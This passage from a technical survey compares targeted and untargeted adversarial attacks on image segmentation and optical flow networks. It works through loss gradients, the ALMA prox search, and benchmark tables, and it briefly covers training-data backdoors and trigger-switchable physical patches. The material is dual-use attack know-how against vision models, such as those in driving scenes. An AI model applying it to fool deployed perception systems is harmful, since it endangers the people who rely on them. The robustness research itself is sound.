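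$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\hat{y}_i \neq t_i\big]\,\nabla_x\, g_{t_i,i}(x^{(s)}), \qquad x^{(s+1)} = x^{(s)} + \alpha_s\,\Delta.$$

There is no sign and no fixed budget, so the size of the step depends on how many pixels are still unfinished. To keep the attack from stalling near the end, the multiplier $\alpha_s$ grows with the overlap between the current prediction and the target:

$$\alpha_s = \beta \cdot \text{IoU}(t,\hat{y}) + \tau.$$

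Here $\beta$ and $\tau$ are small constants, and this $\tau$ has nothing to do with the confidence threshold above.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested the attack on two U-Nets, a common design for medical segmentation. One outlines the optic disc in photographs of the eye, for diagnosing glaucoma, and the other skin lesions. Each of 1,000 attacks used the mask of another image in the same dataset as its target, so the false outline looked medically plausible. When every pixel stayed in the sum throughout, the overlap with the target reached only 47% for the eye images and 43% for the skin images. Dropping finished pixels raised it to 94% and 89%. The growing multiplier added three percentage points for the eye images and none for the skin images.

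The perturbations also shrank, with their average Euclidean norm on the skin images falling from 11.76 with the static mask to 3.88 with the full attack. The largest change to a single value was still 0.16 of the colour range, or about 41 levels, far more than the budgets in the other experiments allowed. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, which is possible because few values change by that much.

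The mask probably helps this much because of the loss it is used with. If the scores $g$ are logits, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is 1 at every pixel, however confident the model already is. Pixels already classified as the target therefore keep contributing to the gradient unless the mask removes them. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_t$, which shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident in the target, so these pixels contribute less even without a mask. A comparison against cross-entropy would show how much the mask adds beyond this effect.

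*Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (Vo, Xie and Patel, 2022) extends the adaptive mask attack to 21 classes and compares it with targeted PGD using cross-entropy on two versions of DeepLabV3. PGD performed better. In the printed examples, its label maps clearly show the target, an aeroplane or a group of three people, while those from the adaptive mask attack do not.

The reported overlap scores compare the prediction after the attack with the original prediction, so a lower score means only that less of the original remains. On the larger model, overlap was 15.8% after PGD and 36.9% after the adaptive mask attack, while pixel accuracy against the original was almost the same, at 55.5% and 55.8%. None of these figures is a targeted success rate, and they come from a small batch of images.

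Vo and colleagues suspect that the adaptive mask attack's gradient becomes too sparse when there are many classes. The formula offers little reason to think so, because every unfinished pixel contributes one term regardless of the number of classes. Poor tuning seems a more likely reason for the attack's failure. On the larger model, its perturbation had nearly 700 times the Euclidean norm of PGD's and still missed the target. The adaptive mask attack depends on constants that have to be retuned for each model, whereas PGD takes a limit on the perturbation as an input.

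### Weights that follow the target's confidence

In the targeted version of CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues reverse the weight. They use one minus the cosine with the target class,

$$w_i = 1 - \cos(p_i, e_{t_i}) = 1 - \frac{p_{t_i,i}}{\|p_i\|_2},$$

so that pixels close to their target count less. Following the full gradient of weight times loss does no harm here, unlike in the untargeted version. With two classes, the weight and the loss both fall as $p_t$ rises, so lowering their product always moves a pixel towards its target.

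The reversed weight addresses a problem that targeted cross-entropy mostly lacks. Cross-entropy gradients already shrink as pixels approach their target class and are largest for pixels far from it, and the weight strengthens both effects. It is meant to make the attack fit the target equally well everywhere, which makes sense if the budget is large enough to reach every pixel. Under a small budget, it could waste effort on pixels that the attack cannot move to their target class.

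The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves in the opposite way. Croce and colleagues use it in their Semantic Ensemble Attack, or SEA, which runs three untargeted attacks and keeps the most damaging results. For a targeted version, they minimise the divergence between the prediction and the target class. Putting $t$ in place of $y$ in the earlier formula gives

$$\nabla_z \ell_{\text{JS}}^{\text{tgt}} = \tfrac12\, p_t \log\!\Big(\frac{1+p_t}{p_t}\Big)(p - e_t).$$

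This gradient vanishes as $p_t$ goes to 1, like the gradient of cross-entropy, but also as $p_t$ goes to 0. With two classes, it is largest at a $p_t$ of about 0.32, just short of the decision boundary.

The table compares gradient lengths in a two-class model, where a pixel has its target label once $p_t$ exceeds 0.5. These values assume that the cosine is constant and that the scores in the adaptive mask attack are logits. Only the ratios within a row matter.

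| Loss | $p_t = 0.01$ | $p_t = 0.4$ | $p_t = 0.6$ | $p_t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Cross-entropy with the 75% threshold | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Adaptive mask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted CosPGD | 1.39 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Targeted Jensen–Shannon | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Only the Jensen–Shannon loss gives more influence to the pixel at 0.4 than to the one at 0.01. It should therefore suit small budgets, where many pixels cannot be moved to the target class. Its drawback is that a pixel whose target class has a probability near zero, such as "grass" in the middle of a bedroom wall, has almost no influence until changes elsewhere have raised its $p_t$. This pixel still needs to change, unlike the pixels that the untargeted version ignores.

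The published evidence on the targeted loss is a set of pictures, with no success rates. Croce and colleagues attacked an ADE20K image at a budget of 2/255, with "grass" or "sky" as the target for every pixel, using 300 steps of APGD with the shrinking budget. The attack completely changed the label map of an ordinarily trained model, so the vanishing gradient did not prevent it from succeeding. An adversarially trained model kept its label map almost intact. That model had been trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, twice the test budget, so the pictures don't show how well it would resist a stronger targeted attack. Croce and colleagues leave targeted versions of their other losses to future work.

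### When the output is a vector

Agnihotri and colleagues tested targeted CosPGD on optical flow, not on segmentation. Optical flow describes how far each pixel moves between two video frames. As *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) explains, a flow network outputs a field of two-dimensional vectors where a classifier outputs one of a finite number of classes. A target is then a vector $t_i$ at every pixel, for instance zero everywhere, as if nothing in the scene were moving. No label flips, so there is no success rate in the earlier sense. The usual measure is the end-point error, the distance between the predicted vector $f_i$ and the target:

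$$\text{EPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f_i - t_i\|_2.$$

A targeted attack tries to reduce the distance between the predicted flow and the target flow to zero. An untargeted attack increases the distance from the true flow, and there is no natural threshold beyond which a flow vector counts as wrong. On the KITTI 2015 driving scenes, with a budget of about 8/255 and zero flow as the target, PGD was 20.7 pixels from the target after three steps and CosPGD was 20.6. After 40 steps, the average distance was 7.3 pixels for PGD and 4.8 for CosPGD. PGD matched the target in some regions but left others, such as the outline of a moving car, largely unchanged. CosPGD's result was more even, as its weighting should make it when the attack is able to move predictions that are far from the target.

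The cosine weight suits optical flow less well than the results suggest. To compute a cosine, Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax to turn each flow vector into two "probabilities", which depend only on the difference between the vector's two components. A zero vector becomes (0.5, 0.5), and so does a movement of five pixels across and five down. If the target is zero flow, the attack therefore gives a pixel with that movement no weight, although its flow is 7.1 pixels from the target. Exact ties must be rare, which may be why the attack still works well. Under a Euclidean limit and with 20 steps, it performed similarly to the dedicated flow attack from *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, which minimises the average distance without weighting pixels.

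### A network that produces the perturbation

The attacks so far compute gradients for the image they attack, or for a set of training images. Chen and colleagues instead train a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass. This method uses the target model's gradients only during training. The target maps are the edited predictions described earlier, in which people vanish, appear or move.

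Their loss looks as if it treated the edited pixels and the rest differently. With $T_i = 1$ for edited pixels and $T_i = 0$ for the others, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(T_i\,(-\log p_{t_i,i}) + (1-T_i)\,(-\log p_{t_i,i})\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{t_i,i}.$$

The two terms differ only in their factors, so the formula as printed is plain cross-entropy to the edited map, the loss that Fischer and colleagues used. The new part is a regulariser, with a weight of 0.01, that trains a second output of the generator to segment the clean image correctly. The theory is that features good for segmenting an image are also good for attacking it.

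The table gives the results against an FCN with a budget of 10 levels. The first figure in each cell is the share of the edited pixels that changed as planned, and the second is the share of the other pixels that kept their labels.

| Dataset of street scenes | People vanish | Fake people appear | People move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
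| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Moving people is the hardest task on every dataset, as expected, since it combines removing and adding them. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding people is easier than removing them, perhaps because the model needs no context to predict a new person. The difference is large on Cityscapes but only two points on BDD100K. They also say that fake people make the surroundings harder to preserve, which holds on BDD100K and Mapillary but not on Cityscapes.

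At about the same budget and on the same dataset, the iterative attack of Fischer and colleagues hid more people and preserved more of the background than this generator. The comparison is rough because the FCNs and the rules for filling the gaps differ. The generator in the table has 4% as many parameters as the model it attacks, and its small size seems to explain much of the shortfall. A generator with twice as many parameters as the target model raised the share of hidden pixels on Cityscapes from 74.7% to 96.3%, while one with 0.3% as many still hid 60.6%. Removing the regulariser lowered the share of hidden pixels by 8 to 12 points, depending on the dataset.

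### Poisoned training data and switchable patches

An attacker who can tamper with training can also impose chosen labels. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies backdoors, in which poisoned training data cause a model to mislabel a victim class when a trigger is present. With "road" as the target class, the attack success rate was 0.94 for cars but 0.01 for trains. Across pairs of classes, success rose with the similarity between the victim and the target, but similarity cannot be the whole explanation, since relabelling cars as sky also worked.

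Perturbing the image may well show the same tendency, because a class that resembles the true one usually starts with a higher $p_t$. The experiments above cannot confirm this because they set the target map by a rule instead of varying only the target class.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, ask more of a single perturbation by giving it several targets. They design a patch, to be stuck on a road sign for example, whose effect changes with a visual trigger such as coloured light or a traffic cone placed nearby. If $x'$ is the scene with the patch and $c$ is the trigger, the conditions are

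$$f(x') = y_1, \qquad f(x' \oplus c) = y_2, \qquad y_1 \neq y_2,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the scene. The loss rewards a different output under each condition. Their tests include three segmentation models, although the five attack goals they define belong to classification, object detection and depth estimation. Their analysis finds that each additional goal makes an effective patch harder to find. Metzen and colleagues met a similar limit when one pattern had to hide the pedestrians in 1,700 images and leave each background alone.

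## Which attack needs the smaller perturbation

In segmentation, a targeted attack is certain to need at least as large a perturbation as an untargeted one only if the target map is wrong at every scored pixel. Many of the maps that researchers use match the ground truth over large areas. Targeted attacks have a reputation for being harder, and *Dual-Flow* (2025), which presents an attack on image classifiers, describes them as "typically more challenging to execute". Testing this for segmentation requires running both attacks on the same models.

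Such tests are easy to misread. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a minimum-norm attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and that different attacks can give different bounds for the same image. For image classifiers, they run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation found. If a single attack needs 80 colour levels for one aim and 0.4 for the other, the first aim may be harder, or the attack may just be worse at it.

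The main comparison is by Rony and colleagues (2023), who had full access to the models and ran eleven versions of seven attacks, each in both untargeted and targeted form. More recent studies, such as those by Matyasko and colleagues and Song and colleagues, mostly measure the damage from untargeted attacks at a fixed perturbation budget. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, includes only untargeted attacks and leaves targeted ones to later versions. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, report that untargeted CosPGD reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 model on Cityscapes from 68.4% to 0.06%. Because that score is so close to zero, it doesn't show how much smaller the perturbation could have been.

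### How ALMA prox searches

Rony and colleagues designed the ALMA prox attack to find small perturbations despite the huge number of conditions. It assigns each pixel $i$ a number $d_i$, the DLR loss with its sign reversed, which is positive while the pixel has its true label and negative once the label is wrong. The road pixel with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has $d_i = 2/3$. For a targeted attack, the numerator of the natural counterpart is the largest of the other logits minus the target's logit, so $d_i$ becomes negative when the target's logit is the largest. With "car" as the target, the same pixel has $d_i = 1$.

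The attack then minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for each pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_{i} m_i\, P(w\,d_i;\, \rho_i, \mu_i), \qquad x+\delta \text{ a valid image}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 or 0 and determines whether the pixel counts, $w$ is a scale shared by all pixels, and $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ control how heavily the attack penalises pixel $i$. The penalty function is

$$P(d;\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac16 \rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1-\max(1,\rho)\,d} & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

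The penalty rises more steeply the further a pixel is from flipping, and flattens out once the pixel has flipped. Its slope is $\mu$ at $d=0$ but only $\mu/4$ at $d=-1$ (for $\rho \le 1$), so pushing a flipped pixel further lowers the penalty only a little.

The multipliers $\mu_i$ all start at 1. At each step, the new value is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the penalty's current slope. For a pixel at $d=-1$, the multiplier drops to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$ after the first step. For a hard-to-flip pixel, the multiplier barely changes at first, because $\rho_i$ starts at 0.01 and the penalty is nearly a straight line. At regular intervals, the attack doubles $\rho_i$ for pixels that have neither flipped nor come sufficiently closer to flipping, which makes their penalties steeper and their multipliers grow.

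The shared scale $w$ sets the weight of the pixel penalties relative to the size of the perturbation. If fewer than 99% of the scored pixels meet the condition, the attack divides $w$ by 0.98, which strengthens all the penalties slightly. Otherwise it divides $w$ by 1.02, which weakens them so that the perturbation can shrink. The scale stays between 0.1 and 1.

An attack needs to succeed on only 99% of the pixels, so ALMA prox gradually ignores the most difficult ones. It includes every scored pixel at the first step, then drops more and more of those with the largest $d_i$. By the last step it ignores 1% of the scored pixels, which is up to 21,000 on a full Cityscapes image. Without this mask, the multipliers of pixels that will never flip could keep growing and make the whole perturbation larger. In a test on one Cityscapes model, the mask made the perturbations slightly smaller.

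The remaining difficulty is the maximum norm. Its gradient involves only the largest colour change in the image, so ordinary gradient descent would reduce one value at a time. ALMA prox first takes a gradient step on the penalties alone and then applies a proximal step, which replaces the perturbation $\delta$ with the solution of

$$\min_{p}\; \tfrac12 \|p-\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|p\|_\infty, \qquad x+p \text{ a valid image}.$$

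The solution stays close to $\delta$ but has a smaller maximum. For any given maximum $\beta$, the best choice is to clip every value of $\delta$ to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, so the attack only has to find $\beta$. Ignoring the limits of the valid colour range, setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\sum_j \max(|\delta_j| - \beta,\, 0) = \lambda.$$

The total amount cut off equals $\lambda$. If the perturbation has three values, 3, 2 and 1, then $\lambda = 1$ clips the 3 to 2, and $\lambda = 3$ clips both the 3 and the 2 to 1. Rony and colleagues find the clipping threshold $\beta$ with a search that takes at most 29 rounds and discards a third of the remaining interval in each. The full attack also adapts the step size for each colour value, as the training algorithm Adam does.

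The attack runs for 500 steps and returns the smallest perturbation it found that reached 99% success. The proximal step adds little computation time. On Cityscapes, the targeted and untargeted versions both took about 162 seconds per image for a DeepLabV3+ model, while PGD with a similar number of gradient computations took 172 seconds.

### Opposite orders on the two datasets

The targets were "background" everywhere on Pascal VOC and the smoothed majority map on Cityscapes. The table gives the median size of the perturbations that ALMA prox found, with the average in brackets, both in colour levels (units of 1/255). Two of the models were built from the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. SegFormer, here in a small version (B0) and a larger one (B3), uses transformer layers, which let distant parts of an image exchange information directly. DDC-AT is an adversarially trained DeepLabV3.

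| Dataset and model | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio of medians, targeted to untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | 0.32 (0.34) | 0.25 (0.26) | 0.8 |
| VOC, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-101 | 0.37 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.30) | 0.8 |
| VOC, FCN | 0.51 (0.56) | 0.32 (0.34) | 0.6 |
| VOC, DDC-AT | 0.78 (2.17) | 0.52 (0.54) | 0.7 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | 0.24 (0.26) | 1.15 (1.17) | 4.8 |
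| Cityscapes, FCN | 0.40 (0.41) | 1.11 (1.12) | 2.8 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer B0 | 0.26 (0.26) | 0.70 (0.70) | 2.7 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer B3 | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.65 (0.66) | 2.0 |
| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 0.81 (1.01) | 3.64 (3.92) | 4.5 |

Untargeted attacks are commonly said to need smaller perturbations than targeted ones. This was true for all five Cityscapes models but false for all four Pascal VOC models. The difference on Cityscapes is too large to come from a few unusual images. For the DeepLabV3+ model, ALMA prox found an untargeted perturbation below 0.55 levels for every validation image, while the median targeted perturbation was 1.15 levels. The targeted perturbation was therefore more than twice as large as the untargeted one on at least half of the images.

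Which model looks more robust also depends on whether the attack is untargeted or targeted. On Cityscapes, the larger SegFormer withstood slightly larger perturbations than DeepLabV3+ under the untargeted attack (0.33 levels against 0.24), but much smaller ones under the targeted attack (0.65 against 1.15).

Attacks on DDC-AT needed between two and three and a half times the perturbation of attacks on the DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 model, whether untargeted or targeted. The difference isn't purely an effect of adversarial training, because the architectures also differ and Rony and colleagues ran DDC-AT on half-size Cityscapes images. For untargeted attacks on DDC-AT with Pascal VOC, the average perturbation is nearly three times the median, so a minority of images needed much larger perturbations, at least with this search.

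On all four ordinarily trained Cityscapes models, rounding to whole colour levels would erase an untargeted perturbation of median size but not a targeted one. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces valid 8-bit images.

### How the choice of attack reverses the order

Other attacks gave very different results on the same models. Rony and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest sufficient budget for PGD, running it for 40 steps at each of 13 budgets. FMN, a minimum-norm attack from image classification, adjusts its budget after each step according to whether the attack is currently succeeding. PDPGD, also from classification, uses a proximal step like that of ALMA prox, but it forces the weights of all the pixels and of the norm to add up to one.

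The table gives medians in colour levels for DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50. A median of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images.

| Attack | VOC, untargeted | VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
| PGD, DLR | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| Dense Adversary Generation, larger step | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
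| FMN | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.97 | 255 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 14.51 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

On Pascal VOC, untargeted attacks need larger perturbations than targeted ones with both ALMA prox and cross-entropy PGD. The untargeted perturbation is about 1.3 times as large with ALMA prox and more than 200 times as large with PGD. Nearly all of the PGD gap comes from its poor search for untargeted perturbations, since ALMA prox succeeds with only 0.32 levels on the median image.

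On Cityscapes, whether the untargeted or targeted attack needs the smaller perturbation depends on the algorithm. On a DeepLabV3+ model, the untargeted attack needs a larger perturbation than the targeted one with PGD, but with PDPGD the targeted attack needs one about 14 times as large as the untargeted. The same reversal occurs on all four ordinarily trained Cityscapes models. Of the eleven attack versions that Rony and colleagues ran on this DeepLabV3+ model, five needed a smaller perturbation for the untargeted aim, three needed a smaller one for the targeted aim, and three failed on most images with both aims.

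The way an attack divides its steps can also affect the size of the perturbation it needs. Rony and colleagues also split PGD's 40 steps into four runs of ten from different starting points. On Pascal VOC, this reduced the untargeted attack's median perturbation from 80.10 to 24.90 levels. On Cityscapes, the targeted attack had needed 3.49 levels with 40 uninterrupted steps, but it failed on every image when the steps were split. Ten steps are probably too few to impose a target segmentation on a whole street scene, whatever the starting point.

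Rony and colleagues note that PDPGD and PGD have opposite strengths but do not explain why. They report that PDPGD gains nothing from dropping the most difficult pixels. Because PDPGD's weights must add up to one, removing some pixels makes the weights of the others change sharply. ALMA prox's multipliers don't depend on each other in this way.

### What the losses explain

The two versions of 40-step PGD differ only in their loss, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of the two losses. In targeted attacks, cross-entropy needed a smaller median perturbation than the DLR loss on all seven ordinarily trained models. In untargeted attacks, the DLR loss needed a smaller median perturbation on six of the seven. The exception was the small SegFormer, where cross-entropy needed 9.31 levels and the DLR loss 23.53.

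The gradients of the two losses may explain this. Untargeted cross-entropy gives the most influence to pixels that are already misclassified, while targeted cross-entropy gives little to pixels that have reached their target class. When an attack must succeed on 99% of the pixels, its last steps have to change the few still needed to reach that threshold, and only the targeted loss gives those pixels the most influence. This is an inference from the formulas, since Rony and colleagues did not measure each pixel's influence.

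Another likely cause is the kind of label map that untargeted cross-entropy produces. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), also by Maag and Fischer, found that an iterative untargeted attack often left only a few predicted classes, spread over large connected areas. If the model labels a whole street scene "road", the road pixels are still correct, and making the model more confident in that label will not bring the attack to 99%. This may be why PGD failed on most Cityscapes images even though the search could try budgets close to the full colour range.

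The same paper compares untargeted and targeted attacks at equal budgets on a DeepLabV3+ model for Pascal VOC. Its targeted attack pulls each pixel toward its least likely class, so the target map contains hardly any correct labels. Maag and Fischer counted every wrong label as a success for both attacks. With several steps, the untargeted attack made 56.7% of the pixels wrong at a budget of 4 levels, 74.9% at 8 and 81.0% at 16. The targeted attack made 64.3%, 82.5% and 91.7% wrong at the same budgets. Overlap between the target and the truth can't explain why the targeted attack caused more errors. The most plausible reason is the cross-entropy loss, given that the runs lasted only 5 to 20 steps.

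Arnab and colleagues made a similar comparison several years earlier, with more networks and a wider range of budgets. Their comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used plain cross-entropy and few steps. Their iterative attacks took one step at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 levels, two at 1 level, five at 4, ten at 8 and 36 at 32.

The table shows the overlap scores of two networks after each attack, where a lower score means more damage. DilatedNet is an older design whose filters are spread out to cover a wider area. In each cell, the first score is for the attack on the true label and the second is for the attack toward the least likely class.

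| Network, dataset and clean score | Steps | 0.25 levels | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC, 75.9 | one | 66.8 / 69.8 | 48.9 / 51.8 | 33.8 / 36.2 | 29.2 / 32.1 | 21.2 / 26.6 |
| PSPNet, VOC, 75.9 | iterative | 66.8 / 69.8 | 51.1 / 58.5 | 16.5 / 20.0 | 7.8 / 11.1 | 2.8 / 5.1 |
| DilatedNet, VOC, 70.4 | one | 55.8 / 61.7 | 34.4 / 32.5 | 20.6 / 9.4 | 17.2 / 6.6 | 9.0 / 4.3 |
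| DilatedNet, VOC, 70.4 | iterative | 55.8 / 61.7 | 41.2 / 48.9 | 16.7 / 9.2 | 11.9 / 5.6 | 8.2 / 4.1 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 74.4 | one | 58.5 / 64.9 | 48.9 / 55.0 | 36.3 / 39.5 | 16.0 / 16.5 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 74.4 | iterative | 58.5 / 64.9 | 40.2 / 46.1 | 16.4 / 26.1 | 8.9 / 16.9 | 4.3 / 8.8 |

On DilatedNet, the more damaging attack changes as the budget grows, while on PSPNet the least-likely-class attack never did more damage than the true-label attack. DilatedNet is closer to the general pattern. Arnab and colleagues tested nine networks on Pascal VOC and six on Cityscapes. With the iterative attacks at 1 level, attacking the true label did more damage on 14 of these 15. At 8 levels, the least-likely-class attack did more damage on 9, though on a few by less than half a point. The single-step attacks show a similar shift. The true-label attack did more damage on 11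 networks at 1 level, and the least-likely-class attack did more on 12 at 8 levels.

The perturbation budget probably matters because it determines which attack's weakness has more effect. With a small budget, few pixels can reach their least likely class, so an attack that accepts the nearest wrong class has the advantage. With a larger budget, many pixels are already misclassified, and untargeted cross-entropy increasingly raises the loss on those pixels instead of flipping the ones that are still correct.

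Arnab and colleagues offer a related explanation for networks with a conditional random field, an added stage that makes predictions very confident. A confident correct prediction has a small loss and a weak gradient, whereas the least likely class has a high loss and a strong gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their attacks use only the sign of the gradient. A gradient equally weak at every pixel would produce the same step as a strong one, unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Differences in gradient strength between pixels matter more, because confident pixels then contribute too little to the summed gradient.

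### What the target maps explain

With ALMA prox, which attack needed the smaller perturbation depended on the dataset. The target maps probably explain this, at least on Pascal VOC. The losses can't, since ALMA prox used the same method on both datasets. Rony and colleagues expected the targeted attack to be easy on Pascal VOC because background is the most common class. The targeted attack has to change only the labels of the objects and keep the rest, while the untargeted attack must make at least 99% of the labels wrong, so it has to make the model label empty background as objects. In one of their examples, the attacked model fills the image with labels for a television monitor, a person and a chair.

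One explanation offered for Cityscapes is the scale of the problem, which has millions of constraints. Scale may explain why so many attacks fail there, but it doesn't explain why targeted attacks are harder, since targeted and untargeted attacks have about the same number of constraints. ALMA prox even needed a smaller untargeted perturbation for DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 on Cityscapes than on Pascal VOC.

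The number of labels that must change doesn't explain the difference either. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* ran untargeted and targeted versions of PGD, ALMA prox and Dense Adversary Generation on five Cityscapes models, using the label map of another street scene as the target. The targeted attacks made only about half of the pixels wrong, and the paper suggests this is because streets and buildings often overlap between scenes. The majority map of Rony and colleagues should match a typical scene at least as well, though they don't report how closely it matches. If so, their targeted attack on Cityscapes had to change no more than about half of the labels, but it still needed two to five times the perturbation of the untargeted attack, which had to change nearly all of them.

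The choice of target labels is a more likely explanation. On Pascal VOC, "background" covers everything outside the twenty object classes, so the attack may only need to suppress the evidence for an object. On Cityscapes, it has to create evidence for a particular class in a particular place, such as a car on an empty stretch of road, while keeping the correct labels nearby. The untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest at each pixel. This explanation is an inference, because Rony and colleagues tested only one target map per dataset, which leaves the effect of the map mixed with that of the dataset. Targeting "road" everywhere on Cityscapes, or a permutation of the classes on Pascal VOC, would help separate the two.

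The figures for both aims are also upper bounds. For each aim, ALMA prox had the smallest median perturbation of the attacks tested on all nine models, but a better search might find smaller perturbations. On Pascal VOC, the medians for DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 are 0.32 levels untargeted and 0.25 targeted, so a modest improvement to the untargeted search could reverse the order. To reverse it on Cityscapes, a new targeted attack would have to reduce the median for that architecture from 1.15 levels to less than 0.24.

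## Whether combining the two objectives makes an attack stronger

An attack can combine both objectives by moving each pixel's prediction away from the true class and toward a chosen wrong one at the same time. The two cross-entropy losses seem to complement each other, since the untargeted loss has little effect on pixels that the model still labels correctly with high confidence, while the targeted loss has most of its effect on those pixels.

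### The sum is a difference of two logits

At a pixel with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the push raises $-\log p_y$ and the pull lowers $-\log p_t$. With equal weights, the attack therefore raises

$$-\log p_y + \log p_t = \Big(-z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(-z_t + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}\Big) = z_t - z_y.$$

Both losses contain the logarithm of the sum, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other and leaves the target's logit minus the true class's logit. The road pixel with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for road, pavement and car has a cross-entropy of 0.17 for road and 3.17 for car. With "car" as the target, the combined objective is 0.17 − 3.17 = −3, which equals the car logit minus the road logit, 1 − 4.

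The gradients with respect to the logits are just as easy to add. The push follows $p - e_y$, the pull follows $e_t - p$, and their sum is $e_t - e_y$. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the true class, 0.1 to the target and 0.2 to a third class. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push:}\quad & (0.7,\,0.1,\,0.2) - (1,\,0,\,0) = (-0.3,\;0.1,\;0.2),\\
\text{pull:}\quad & (0,\,1,\,0) - (0.7,\,0.1,\,0.2) = (-0.7,\;0.9,\,-0.2),\\
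\text{both:}\quad & (-1,\;1,\;0).
\end{aligned}$$

The pull makes up most of the sum at this stage. Once the attack has succeeded and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the push is (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2) and the pull is only (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2). Their sum is still (−1, 1, 0).

With a weight $a$ on the push and $b$ on the pull, the gradient is

$$a(p - e_y) + b(e_t - p) = b\,e_t - a\,e_y + (a-b)\,p.$$

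The last term vanishes only when the weights are equal. In the example, doubling the push gives (−1.3, 1.1, 0.2), which also raises the third class's score, while doubling the pull gives (−1.7, 1.9, −0.2), which lowers it. Extra push therefore suits an untargeted attack, where the third class is as good an outcome as the target, and extra pull suits a targeted one.

### Finished pixels count as much as unfinished ones

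In a two-class model, the push is $(1-p_y)(-1, 1)$ and the pull is $p_y(-1, 1)$. Both point in the same direction at every pixel and differ only in length. On a two-class image classifier, PGD would take the same step with either loss or with both, because it keeps only the sign of the gradient. On a segmentation model, combining the losses changes how much each pixel contributes to the gradient. The table gives the gradient lengths.

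| Loss | $p_y = 0.9$ | $p_y = 0.5$ | $p_y = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| Pull only | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Both, equal weights | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When the untargeted and targeted objectives are added, the gradient at each pixel stays the same size as the attack succeeds there. Suppose the true class has probability 0.01 at the 60% of pixels where the attack is finished and 0.9 at the rest. The finished pixels then supply 94% of the total gradient length under the untargeted objective, 2% under the targeted one and 60% under the sum. Adding the targeted objective to an untargeted attack corrects much of its main defect, which is that finished pixels dominate the gradient. But adding the untargeted objective to a targeted attack removes its main advantage, which is that unfinished pixels dominate. A combined attack therefore needs a mask that drops finished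 pixels.

Unequal weights can partly replace the mask. With two classes, the length of a pixel's gradient is proportional to $a(1-p_y) + b\,p_y$, where $a$ is the weight of the push, $b$ is the weight of the pull and $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. If $a$ is a tenth of $b$, a pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ counts about an eighth as much as one with $p_y = 0.9$, and its small remaining gradient helps to keep it misclassified. Weighting is less reliable with more classes. A pixel with probabilities of 0.01 for the true class, 0.01 for the target and 0.98 for a third class is already misclassified, which is all an untargeted attack requires, yet the pull on it still has a length of 1.39.

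The identity also reveals a combined objective inside attacks that researchers call untargeted. If the target at each step is whichever wrong class currently has the largest logit, the sum becomes

$$\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y,$$

which is the margin loss. An untargeted margin attack thus combines push and pull, with a target that can move during the run. A fixed target cannot improve on the best result available to it, because $z_t - z_y$ is never larger than the margin. On the road pixel, the margin attack has to close a gap of 2 to pavement, while the fixed target "car" requires closing a gap of 3.

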